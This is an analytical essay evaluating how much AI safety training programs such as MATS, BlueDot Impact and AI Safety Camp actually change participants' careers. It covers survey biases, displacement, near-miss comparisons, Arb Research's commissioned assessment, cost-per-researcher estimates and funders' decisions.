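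Combining "possibly" with "probably" hides most of the information in the answers. Someone can honestly tick "possibly" if they think there was a one in ten chance that their paper would not have existed without MATS. Suppose "possibly" means a 20 percent chance on average and "probably" means 80 percent. MATS would then be responsible for about eight of the 38 people's publications if they all chose "possibly", and about 30 if they all chose "probably". MATS could narrow this range by publishing the two counts separately.

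Even when a paper would clearly not have existed without the program, that is weak evidence that the program changed the fellow's career. A fellow who spends ten weeks on a mentor's idea might otherwise have written a different paper somewhere else. The questions about jobs have a similar problem. Only 8 percent of alumni said that MATS had not contributed to their progress through job applications, but a program can contribute to someone getting a job that they would have got anyway.

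Alumni also can't know what would have happened without the program. Some will credit it out of gratitude, and others will credit their own ability and underrate the program's help. Specific accounts are more useful than checkbox answers. One respondent wrote that the skills and workshop paper from MATS "led directly" to a job in alignment. An employer could confirm whether the paper had mattered, but not that the respondent would have had no paper to show without MATS.

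### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact made a more serious attempt. Its alignment course in 2022 received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of £440 per student. The number working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123 by early 2024, an increase of 105. (BlueDot gives the later share as 37 percent, though 123 of 342 is 36.)

BlueDot then checked the 105 newcomers' applications to the course. Eighty-five had already said that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans. Only 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or hadn't planned that far. BlueDot concluded that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although it counts all 20 in its closing summary. It claims that the course helped the other 85 move faster and do better work.

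This is a good way to analyse before-and-after data, and it cuts the apparent number of conversions by four-fifths. On BlueDot's figures, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20 conversions. Even £7,500 would be cheap for a career. The 20 conversions are 6 percent of those offered places, close to the 8 percent that Arb Research counted as plausible career changes at AI Safety Camp.

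The number 20 could be too high or too low. People who apply for a course on AI alignment already have some interest in it, whatever they write about their career plans, and might have pursued a career in it without the course. ChatGPT also drew wide attention to AI between the two counts, and BlueDot noted that there were far more opportunities in AI safety by the second. But applicants had a reason to sound committed, so a few of the 85 may have been less sure of their plans than they claimed, and the course may have convinced them.

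BlueDot could have compared its participants with the 108 applicants to whom it did not offer a place. It had asked all applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, so it could have looked these people up in the same way as the participants. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would have been informative if, say, a fifth of them had entered the field too. Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run BlueDot's courses, was therefore too pessimistic in writing in 2024 that "you'll never know the counterfactual" because people take a course when they are already interested.

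### Fellows who would have come unpaid

The auditor of the 17 programs thinks the most significant finding in the 2024 MATS report may be that 30 percent of respondents, about 22 people, would have come without a stipend. The auditor argues that people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research without the program.

That is plausible, but the answer also fits the opposite explanation. A person with a good job offer from an AI safety organisation has little reason to work unpaid. The 22 may have valued MATS so highly because they had no other way into the field, in which case the program made more difference to them than to anyone else. Some may have had savings. The question was also hypothetical, and the people answering it had already received the money.

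In a related defence of MATS, Kidd argues that the best applicants would presumably take a job immediately if they could get one, since MATS pays less than a full-time job and carries less prestige than an offer from an established safety organisation. This is a fair argument that most fellows had no better offer at the time, but it doesn't show that they would still have had none six months later.

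MATS could test both explanations by asking all applicants for the lowest stipend they would accept, before it decides whom to admit, and then following up with those it rejects. If most of the rejected applicants who were willing to come unpaid enter the field anyway, the auditor is right about that group.

### Who else would have taken the job

Even if MATS gets a fellow a job, the field gains little when the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Economists call this displacement, and few evaluations of training programs can measure it.

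Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether a job-placement program for unemployed young people in France made it harder for others to find work. They varied the proportion who received help across local labour markets and chose the individuals at random, so they could check whether people who got no help did worse where many of their competitors got it. After eight months, those assigned to the program were significantly more likely to have a stable job. The gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly from jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have got, particularly where educated workers were competing with each other and where jobs were scarce. The program had very little net benefit, though an ordinary comparison of participants and non-participants would have made it look successful.

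AI safety differs from the French labour market in many ways, but educated people do compete for its jobs. The expected displacement depends on whether the field has too few good candidates or too few jobs. MATS's recruitment post for summer 2026 described the field's central problem as "talent-constrained". The 2026 evidence supports that description for some kinds of job but not others.

There appear to be fewer jobs for junior researchers than people to fill them. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026 and describes the supply of young researchers as strong. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on one day in June. Only 6 percent, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had explicitly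 senior titles. Eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs are never publicly listed. Still, the count fits the shortage of supervisors that employers described to MATS. The shortage led those employers to hire only people who needed little supervision. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

Employers do seem to lack candidates for other roles. Żurek finds shortages of research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, but warns that much of the review draws on MATS and a handful of grantmakers. The organisers of a 2026 residency for generalists reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract five or fewer.

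The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* are harder to classify. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects role, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. If caution keeps those posts empty, a program that gives employers reliable information about candidates could fill some of them, which would add people to the field rather than only change who gets hired.

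On this evidence, a fellow who takes a junior research post at an employer with 20 good candidates adds roughly the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done. A fellow who fills a post that had been open for a year adds much more. A fellow who founds an organisation also adds much more, because it creates positions for other people, although it may compete with existing organisations for grants and senior staff.

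Programs could learn a lot about displacement by asking employers who hire an alum what they would have done if that person had not applied. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, came close to this when it noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. Even then, the employer might have found someone equally good another way.

### Applicants who just missed

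Near-miss applicants are those who fell just short of admission. In a large application round, they usually differ very little from the last people admitted, so comparing the later careers of these two groups is much fairer than comparing fellows with all rejected applicants.

The auditor proposes a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers plot applicants' outcomes against their application scores. If outcomes improve smoothly with the score but jump at the admission cutoff, the size of the jump estimates the program's effect, because nothing else should change suddenly at that point. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often visible online, so applicants would not have to fill in a survey.

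The design works best if scores near the cutoff depend heavily on luck, and they probably do. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS data, ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This evidence is limited because mentors rated only admitted fellows. Application data might predict little among these strong applicants and still distinguish them from the people MATS rejected. This limitation matters less the closer applicants are to the cutoff.

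Research funders have used near misses as a comparison group for years. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. Among those who remained, however, scientists who had narrowly missed had 16.1 percent of their papers from the first five years among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners.

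Part of the explanation could be that rejection drove out the weaker scientists. To check, Wang and colleagues removed enough narrow winners to equalise the dropout rates, choosing those whose removal would most improve the winners' results. The near misses still performed better. Comparing only the people still in the field would therefore have made the grant look bad for research and hidden its effect on who stayed. A study of AI safety fellowships would have to follow all applicants, including those who left the field.

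The result also complicates the comparison, because rejection can discourage some people and apparently spur others on. In a funding competition described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, applicants just above the threshold later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because the rejected applicants stopped competing. If rejection by MATS makes some people give up on AI safety, the gap between fellows and near misses includes that harm and overstates how much better off the field is than it would be without MATS.

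### Fitting the design to MATS

A regression discontinuity design needs a cutoff that determines who gets in, and MATS doesn't quite have one. In the summer 2026 round, scores determined who could apply to particular mentors, but offers depended on the mentors' rankings. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, had the same problem with NIH postdoctoral fellowships, where staff made a second selection after reviewers had scored the applications. They rejected the discontinuity design and instead compared fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds.

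The score cutoff at MATS would be almost useless for creating a comparison group. According to *MATS fellow selection*, mentors ranked hardly any of the applicants who had only just cleared it, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff had nearly the same chance of a place, close to zero. The waiting list, which had about 63 people in that round, is more promising because everyone on it had presumably impressed at least one mentor.

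With about 120 people who got offers in one group, these 63 in the other, and around 70 percent of them ending up in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points either way. The study could reliably detect an effect only if it were 20 points or more. Four cohorts of that size would lower that minimum to about 10 points. Including only the lowest-ranked people who got offers would make the comparison fairer but shrink the sample further.

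The true effect could easily be smaller than ten points. Heggeness and colleagues estimated that the NIH fellowships raised the chance of a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. A few months at MATS might have a larger or smaller effect on getting a first job, but detecting a five-point effect would take well over 1,000 people in each group. A program as small as LASR Labs could not run a useful study alone. The auditor proposes pooling several programs, which would show the average effect across all of them but provide little information about any single one.

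Some near misses also apply again, and others presumably go to a rival fellowship. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and they made up 86 of the 188 people whom at least one mentor ranked. An evaluator might want to leave both groups out of the comparison group. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) did something similar in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which compared winners of British medical research awards with rejected finalists. They excluded 45 finalists who had won an early-career award elsewhere, then found that the winners gained more later funding but did not publish more or get cited more overall.

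Leaving out rejected applicants who later joined another fellowship or a later MATS cohort removes some of the most successful people from the comparison group, which makes the program look better. If the study keeps them in, it measures the effect of getting into MATS now, when rejected applicants can still join other fellowships or reapply. That estimate is probably more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places.

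A near-miss study compares only people near the admissions cutoff, so it can't estimate a program's effect on the best fellows, which is a serious gap if a few outstanding alumni do most of the good. The auditor replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may change more for marginal ones. Both points could be true, because speeding up one exceptional researcher's career by six months might be worth more than turning several average applicants into researchers. A near-miss study would measure only the second effect.

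Using applicants' information to study their careers also raises a legal and ethical question, because they provided it so that a program could decide whether to admit them. The auditor recommends either asking past applicants for new consent or documenting a legitimate interest in the research, with names removed from the data and no results reported for individuals. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox.

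### Admission by lottery

Random assignment would avoid most of these difficulties. A program could admit its clear favourites as usual and choose at random among the applicants it can barely tell apart.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, has run two randomised trials. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to one-to-one careers calls and 161 of 321 applicants to an online course. Six months later, both invited groups reported more promising changes than their control groups on some measures. In the calls trial, the share of people who had found a new role they thought would help animals was about ten percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group.

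But many people never answered the second survey, and more of them dropped out of the control groups than out of the invited groups. Randomising the invitations could not prevent the resulting nonresponse bias. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, the effects were similar in size but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' roles on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing answers, and found encouraging results. The follow-up lasted about a year at most, which is short for a career change.

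A fellowship changes a person's life more than a one-hour call does, so a lottery for places would feel harsher. In the 2026 discussion of the audit, one commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified. This might make losing easier to accept, and it would also make the experiment more informative. If employers trusted the certificate, both groups could show they had passed the same screening, so any remaining difference in outcomes would come mostly from what the fellows learned and whom they met.

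### Kidd's objections

Kidd replied to the audit that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that not every placement needs to be counterfactual. That goal is reasonable, but the claim that MATS gets people into these careers faster is also causal. The auditor pointed out that this claim may even be easier to study, because researchers can compare the time from application to first job between fellows and near misses.

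Kidd's case against randomising is stronger. Mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and want only the best. MATS regards them as its main clients and cannot make them accept a fellow chosen by lottery. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within a few years, and thinks even slightly worse matches for the top mentors could do lasting damage. The most important results, such as new organisations and leading research roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, which Kidd considers a long wait.

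These are good reasons for MATS not to hold a lottery. But the auditor replied that they apply much less to a retrospective study, which would use decisions MATS has already made and so wouldn't force mentors to take anyone or make any cohort worse. Nor would anyone have to wait for results, because more than two years have passed since the summer 2024 fellows finished and since MATS turned down that year's other applicants.

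One commenter worried that a program could run such a study privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. To guard against this, a program could publicly register its outcome definitions and analysis beforehand, and have someone judge which applicants work in AI safety without knowing who was admitted. ML4Good has said it will aim to publish a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next cohort.

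Part of Kidd's objection still holds, because the outcomes MATS values most are rare and a near-miss study is poor at detecting changes in rare events. If 10 percent of fellows and 5 percent of near misses founded an organisation, a study would need more than 400 people in each group to find the difference reliably. MATS has trained 631 people in total, and most of them were far from the cutoff.

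## The commissioned assessment of AI Safety Camp

Most programs that estimate their counterfactual impact do so themselves, but AI Safety Camp paid an outside research consultancy, Arb Research. In January 2024, Arb concluded that 5 to 10 percent of the camp's participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. Placement rates cannot provide such an estimate of conversion, but this one depends mainly on the careers of eight people.

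### The evaluators and their ties to the camp

Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, the camp's organisers at the time, commissioned the assessment from Arb. They paid $10,000 for it from separate funding, as an organiser disclosed in the forum discussion. Arb's middle estimates of the camp's cost per new researcher were higher than that.

Sam Holton led the investigation and, according to one organiser, had no connection with the camp. Holton wrote the report with Misha Yagudin, one of Arb's directors, while David Mathers and Patricia Lim collected the data. Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Arb disclosed these ties in a note added to the report. It described Holton's investigation as independent, but said it had invited both directors and both organisers to comment before publication.

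The ties are closer than the note suggests. The camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of camp conversations. Leech, a director of Arb, also answered the survey of 24 people and gave one of its most favourable answers, as one of the few respondents who called the camp pivotal. The report presents Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. There is no reason to think that Leech's answer was dishonest, and Leech had as much right to give it as any other alum.

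### From 101 participants to eight

Arb chose to count new researchers because of a formula borrowed from the economics of growth:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Allocation is how well the field matches researchers to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arb Research argued that the last three factors have ceilings, while the number of researchers can keep growing, and that a camp of a few months probably can't change those three for long. This is a good argument about growth over many decades, but in the short run a 10 percent rise in any of the four factors raises output by the same 10 percent, and a young field may be far below its ceilings. Arb also said that the other three factors were very hard to measure, which is a more convincing reason for leaving them out.

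Arb surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 answers, a response rate of about 10 percent. Because it expected the survey to attract people with strong opinions, it also researched the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Those camps were old enough for participants' later research to have appeared, and all three took place online.

Arb looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed directly from it. Twenty-one of the 101 met this test. Arb then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed careers. It gave Fabien Roger, by then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, as a typical case, and considered Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI,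 the most impactful of the eight.

Four of the survey's 24 respondents (17 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate drops to 4 of 249, or 1.6 percent. Later in the report, Arb says the camp was pivotal for five respondents and doesn't explain the difference. With five, the two rates become 21 and 2 percent.

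Other answers suggest that people valued the camp without owing their careers to it. Fourteen of 20 respondents had mentioned their camp work in later applications, but only two of the 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job.

Arb judged 7.9 percent the most reasonable of its figures. Holton gave a 70 percent chance that the true rate would be between 5 and 10 percent if the camp continued in the same form. The result surprised Holton, who had expected virtually everyone to be on the way to AI safety already.

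### The price of a new researcher

To turn the rate into a cost, Arb Research assumed 100 participants a year and took the two ends of the organisers' proposed budget, $60,000 and $300,000. At 5 to 10 percent, the camp would produce five to ten new researchers. That gives four estimates:

- $6,000 each, with the small budget and ten new researchers
- $12,000 each, with the small budget and five
- $30,000 each, with the large budget and ten
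- $60,000 each, with the large budget and five

Arb's summary gives only the middle two figures, $12,000 and $30,000, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. The range is also hard to interpret because the two figures come from different budgets. A $60,000 camp would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per new researcher, and a $300,000 camp would cost $30,000 to $60,000, so the range in the summary doesn't describe the uncertainty for either camp.

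Ellen reported spending $189,000 on the tenth edition, which ran after Arb's report came out. This included $110,000 on salaries for three organisers and $76,000 on stipends. At Arb's conversion rates, that would be $19,000 to $38,000 per new researcher if there were 100 participants, or $15,000 to $29,000 if there were 130, the number of team members Arb gives for the ninth edition. The spending therefore fits Arb's range quite well, and the doubt is mostly about how many participants become researchers.

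Spending also leaves out the participants' time. If 100 people each work ten hours a week for 12 weeks, they contribute about six years of full-time work, or seven to 15 months for each new researcher. Much of that time benefits the participants, who are there to learn, but a full accounting would include it.

Arb compared its result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which at the time funded individual researchers and people training to become researchers. A year of training cost about $53,000. Arb concluded that the camp compared well even if every such grant produced a new researcher. But the camp usually works with people at an earlier stage. If someone who discovers AI safety at the camp then needs a year's training grant, the total is $65,000 to $83,000. Arb acknowledged that the two kinds of spending complement each other and are hard to compare directly.

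Arb also asked whether a funder should pay about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year or about $40,000 to create a new one. It didn't explain why it used $40,000, which is above its own middle range. A commenter from MATS called the comparison a false equivalence, since somebody has to train good researchers before a funder can support them. Arb leaned slightly towards creating researchers, but warned that this would not advance the field if the real shortage was money. About a year later, Ellen wrote in an appeal for an 11th edition that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to funding for salaries and the management of organisations, which on Arb's reasoning weakens the case for the camp.

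### How far eight people can go

Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, eight out of 101 is a small count, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent. A 70 percent interval runs from about 5 to 11 percent, which is almost exactly the range Holton gave a 70 percent chance. Holton's range therefore allows for sampling error, but not for mistakes about who was a convert or for differences in later camps.

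The table shows the cost per new researcher for 100 participants a year.

| Conversion rate | Basis | $60,000 a year | $189,000 a year | $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, counting silence as no | $37,000 | $118,000 | $187,000 |
| 4% | Low end of the 95% interval | $15,000 | $47,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% | Arb's lower rate | $12,000 | $38,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $38,000 |
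| 10% | Arb's upper rate | $6,000 | $19,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% | High end of the 95% interval | $4,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that none of the 225 people who didn't answer were converts. It still matters for comparing the camp with other uses of the money, because at 1.6 percent, a camp that spends $189,000 pays more for each new researcher than Arb's figure of $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work.

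### What a first publication shows

Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone whose output jumps after the camp may not have needed it. Arb's two tests do little to solve this problem, because they measure what people had done before the camp, not what they were planning to do.

A student might read about alignment for two years, decide to make a career of it, and then join the camp for practice. If the student published a first paper a year later, Arb's method would count them as a convert, although the camp may have changed nothing. Young people without publications often publish something within a few years, and the method has no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the camp.

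The method also misses people whose careers the camp did change. A machine-learning researcher who first thought about AI safety at the camp and then moved into the field would fail the first test because of earlier papers on AI. Someone who left the camp for a government job in AI policy might never publish. These cases could well be as common as the student's, particularly in a camp that welcomes people with professional experience.

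The survey gives a rough idea of how the errors might balance. Of the 12 respondents who credited the camp with some influence on their direction, four called it pivotal and eight said they were already heading for the field. If the same proportion holds for the 21 people with first publications, seven of them are converts, close to Arb's eight. But if Arb's second test did not remove the people who were already heading for the field, the same proportion applies to the remaining eight, and only about three are converts, or 3 percent of the 101.

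A rate between 3 and 8 percent seems a fair reading of the evidence, though the survey is too small for a very precise estimate. At the tenth edition's spending and 100 participants, that would be about $24,000 to $63,000 for each new researcher. Even the higher figure might be good value if the researcher stays in the field for a decade.

The camp presumably still has its old applications. If so, it could check in an afternoon which of the 21 people were already planning a career in AI safety when they applied, as BlueDot Impact did for its 2022 course.

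### Objections and replies

One commenter thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to treat them as one program. Arb largely agreed, replying that it trusted the data from the three online camps more because the early camps met in person and probably attracted people who were more committed to begin with. A second reply conceded that the report could have put more emphasis on the fact that its main estimate probably doesn't generalise.

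It is hard to tell whether this makes the camp look more or less effective than it is. One former participant said the main benefit was encouragement, which they thought worked about 20 times better in person, in which case the online camps understate what the early ones achieved. Ellen has described the third and fourth camps as the lowest in quality, the fourth because COVID forced a sudden move online. Arb's sample includes the fourth camp. But the camp has since grown from 32 team members to 130 and now relies on research leads who are often fairly inexperienced. Nobody has measured how many people this newer format converts.

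The more fundamental complaint was about quality. A critic argued that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so an evaluator should add up the value of the research that alumni produce instead of counting alumni. The critic also noted that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, and that neither had appeared at a top conference. An organiser replied that the list covers only work done in the camp, and that most of the benefit comes from what people learn there and use later.

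That answers the point about the list, but not the one about counting alumni without weighing the quality of their work. Arb Research did not judge research quality because it considered this too difficult, and used simpler measures that it admitted were flawed. As a result, an outstanding researcher and someone who published one weak paper count the same. The organisers accepted that quality mattered. They said they had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about what would have happened without the camp, and promised the results in a second report. That report does not appear to have come out.

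The critic also objected that the camp had paid for its own evaluation. An organiser replied that they had asked Arb for honesty, had not tried to influence the result and were unlikely to hire Arb again, so Arb had no future contract to protect. Another participant in the discussion was unpersuaded and argued that people feel indebted to whoever pays them and rarely criticise them strongly in public. The second organiser agreed that commissioned evaluators seldom dare to criticise their clients, and advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt".

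Arb published several unflattering findings, including the 1.6 percent figure and its doubts about whether the participants had needed the camp, so deliberate flattery is unlikely. The payment and the friendships are more likely to have influenced small judgements, such as which of eight borderline careers counted as a change of direction. Outsiders can't check those judgements because Arb has not published its reasoning on each case.

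MATS raised a different objection in its comment on the assessment, writing that much of its own impact comes from acceleration, which a count of converts ignores. It added that several MATS alumni credited the camp with helping them learn to lead research, and it considered leaving this out a mistake when the field is short of research leads. Arb replied that it had treated effects it couldn't model or measure well as negligible, to keep its estimate conservative. This is reasonable for estimating the camp's total benefit, but it doesn't make the count of converts conservative, because that count may include people who would have entered the field anyway.

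Programs also share alumni, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. One commenter had left a job and entered alignment through the camp, then joined EleutherAI's online community because the camp's mentors spent time there. The commenter took BlueDot's course in parallel and later attended two phases of MATS before getting a grant for independent research. An organiser added the story to the camp's records, but BlueDot and MATS could fairly add it to theirs too. MATS suggested judging each program by how well it moves people from one stage of a pipeline to the next. The camp's organisers rejected the idea of a pipeline, since some people attend the camp more than once and former research leads return as ordinary team members.

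### Research years per million dollars

Another commenter asked how the camp compared with the programs in a cost-effectiveness model from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, a year of research weighted by its quality and, in this version, by how soon it happens.

Holton did a quick calculation in the comments on the AI Safety Camp report. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten research years, $1 million buys about 333 research years. Holton found this similar to the center's estimate for one of its own training programs.

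A reply identified two problems. In the model, a research engineer counts for a tenth of a research scientist, but Holton had treated everyone as a scientist. The model also discounts future work by 20 percent a year, so the first year counts in full, the second as 0.8, the third as 0.64 and so on. Even an endless career adds up to only five discounted years, so a total of ten is impossible.

Holton accepted both points. Ten years of actual work come to about 4.5 after discounting. Assuming that half the new researchers become scientists, and ignoring the engineers, the result falls to

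333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 research years per $1 million

Holton added that the real number would be even lower, because the camp's participants are new to the field and take time to become researchers. A three-year delay would halve the number to about 38. The estimate had seemed to agree with the center's figure only because of the mistakes.

The choice of cost and conversion rate matters at least as much. With the same corrections and the three-year delay, $1 million produces about 95 research years at a cost of $12,000 per researcher, but about six at $187,000, the most pessimistic figure in the table above. The unit is supposed to adjust for quality, but Arb had no data on the quality of anyone's research, so all of these numbers rely on assumed quality.

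Holton's calculation was a rough one in a comment thread, not part of the report. It still shows how quickly these estimates can change, because a few exchanges with one informed reader reduced the result by more than three-quarters without any new information about the camp.

### What funders did

The organisers badly needed a good result. They had run the ninth edition without pay, and they told potential donors for the tenth that AI Safety Camp was out of funding. In the same appeal, they quoted Arb's range of $12,000 to $30,000 as a preliminary result.

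In the discussion that followed Arb's assessment, an evaluator who had reviewed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund explained an earlier recommendation against funding it. The evaluator was happy with the fund's grants to the first camps, but was unexcited by almost all the research leads and projects proposed for the later one and thought them markedly worse than in previous years. The evaluator therefore did not want to rely on the impact of past camps, as Arb seemed to do. This is a serious objection to using Arb's estimate for a grant decision, because the rate describes people who attended between about 2020 and 2022, and a funder has to decide about people who haven't attended yet.

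Other funders were more favourable but gave modest amounts. For the tenth edition, Ellen lists $65,500 raised through the donation platform Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in small early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made no main grant. The feedback included praise for the camp as a project worth a lot of support, but the general explanation was that about 100 projects were competing and money had become tighter. These sums come to $103,000, well short of the $189,000 the edition cost, so the camp must have had other money. In mid-2024, Ellen announced that the organisers had found enough to cover salaries and back pay, but did not name the source.

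Raising money for the 11th edition was no easier. Ellen's public record of donations lists about $45,000 for it on Manifund, $32,000 of it from two gifts. Austin Chen, who made a small donation, was puzzled that others weren't more interested and wondered whether quality had dropped. Chen also had doubts about the camp's projects to pause AI development and about the departure of Linsefors, who was taking a break from organising. Ellen's appeal no longer included Arb's cost estimate. The donors who explained their gifts mentioned their own experience, the camp's reputation and its low cost. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Arb had singled out as the most impactful of the survey's pivotal respondents, gave again because of the "track record".

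A commenter on the AI Safety Camp funding case suggested letting donors fund technical research and advocacy separately, since many people might want to fund only one. The organisers were reluctant because they spend more than half their time on communications and logistics that serve every team, and they feared that separate fundraising would cause internal conflict.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $200,000 for the camp, its largest recent grant, including a $110,000 pledge to match other people's donations. The round had six evaluators on its main track and three on each of two specialised tracks, fairness and freedom. The camp's whole $200,000 came from the freedom track, which recommended nothing for MATS. The main track recommended $289,000 for MATS.

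The evaluators were choosing among many applicants, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean they thought a program worthless. But informed people reached opposite decisions about the same two programs, and a better conversion estimate might not have settled their disagreement. One of the three freedom-track evaluators was the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose endorsement the camp uses in its appeals. The endorsement includes the sentence "Everyone says they are great", which is a judgement about the camp's reputation, not Arb's figures. The fund doesn't publish how each evaluator voted.

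With this support, the camp continued, scheduling its 11th edition for January to April 2026. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen then asked for a minimum of $20,000 and a target of $90,000 for the next one. At that point, $90,000 of the matching money was still available. A later version of the appeal puts the remainder at $50,000, and Ellen's record shows a single $40,000 gift in between, which would explain the change. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave the camp $85,000 in 2021, is closing.

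The organisers plan to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which may partly address the fund evaluator's complaint. Their 2026 appeal contains no new estimate of impact, although one would now be fairly easy to produce. The ninth edition ended more than two years ago, so its alumni have had more time to publish than those of the sixth had when Arb released its report. If the camp traced the ninth edition's 130 team members in the same way and found ten converts, the combined rate would still be about 8 percent, but the 95 percent interval would narrow to between 5 and 12 percent. The results would also be the first evidence on whether the larger camp, with its less experienced research leads, converts people as often as the old one did.

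## Audits and funder reviews of the wider field

Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programs in 2026 and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. For the others, the public has the programs' own figures and what it can infer from the decisions of funders who have seen more information.

### The audit of 17 programs

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. She had no stake in any of the programs and had attended none of them. But she offers to help design the studies she recommends, so she has a mild professional interest in demand for such studies.

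She used AI to search for each program's claims and extract them, then checked every figure against the live web page. She counted how many programs published each of five things:

| Published by the program | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
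| A response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline rate | 2 |

Thomas-Walters assessed programs' reporting and did not measure their effects on participants, so an excellent program could fail on all five counts. She stresses that she isn't criticising individual programs, most of which are small and have nobody trained in evaluation.

She checked each figure against the live page, which catches numbers that the AI misread or made up, but not documents it missed. The two zeros are the most vulnerable to this, since a single overlooked report would make either of them wrong. The zero for comparison groups has held up so far. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length and did not point to a comparison group.

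Some of the 17 entries also overlap. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs workshops for students, has its own entry, and so do two of its programs, SPAR and Pathfinder. The audit therefore covers at most 15 organisations.

### Checking some of the entries

Thomas-Walters gives MATS's response rate as 46 percent, which matches MATS's own report. The other program with a response rate is probably AI Safety Camp, since Arb's assessment gives a rate of about 10 percent. The camp is probably also the program with a full cost per outcome.

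Her figure of 60 scholars for a MATS cohort was about right for winter 2023–24 but is now out of date. Kidd has since described cohorts of 100 fellows twice a year, with plans for 120, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year. She gives small cohorts as the reason most programs couldn't study their own effects alone, but a study of the MATS waiting list would need roughly four cohorts, which MATS now runs in about 16 months. MATS therefore has less need to pool its data with other programs than she suggests.

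The zero for outcome measures fixed in advance is a little harsh on ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp in London. In *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, Li, JamesH and Fox (2024) judged that year's program by four criteria: finding good participants, teaching them machine-learning skills, bringing them into the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. ARENA used nearly the same four for its program in January and February 2026, so it had set its aims long before that cohort arrived. But an outcome measure has to be more specific than these aims, such as the share of participants with a full-time safety job six months later. ARENA called the earlier program successful by its criteria and the later one extremely successful, but criteria this broad could easily support either verdict.

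Some of the audit's general statements are too strong:

- Thomas-Walters writes that every program rejects a large majority of its applicants, which would give each of them a ready-made comparison group. BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants for its 2022 course. AI Safety Camp counted 222 applications for its teams in 2024, and its ninth edition had about 130 team members.
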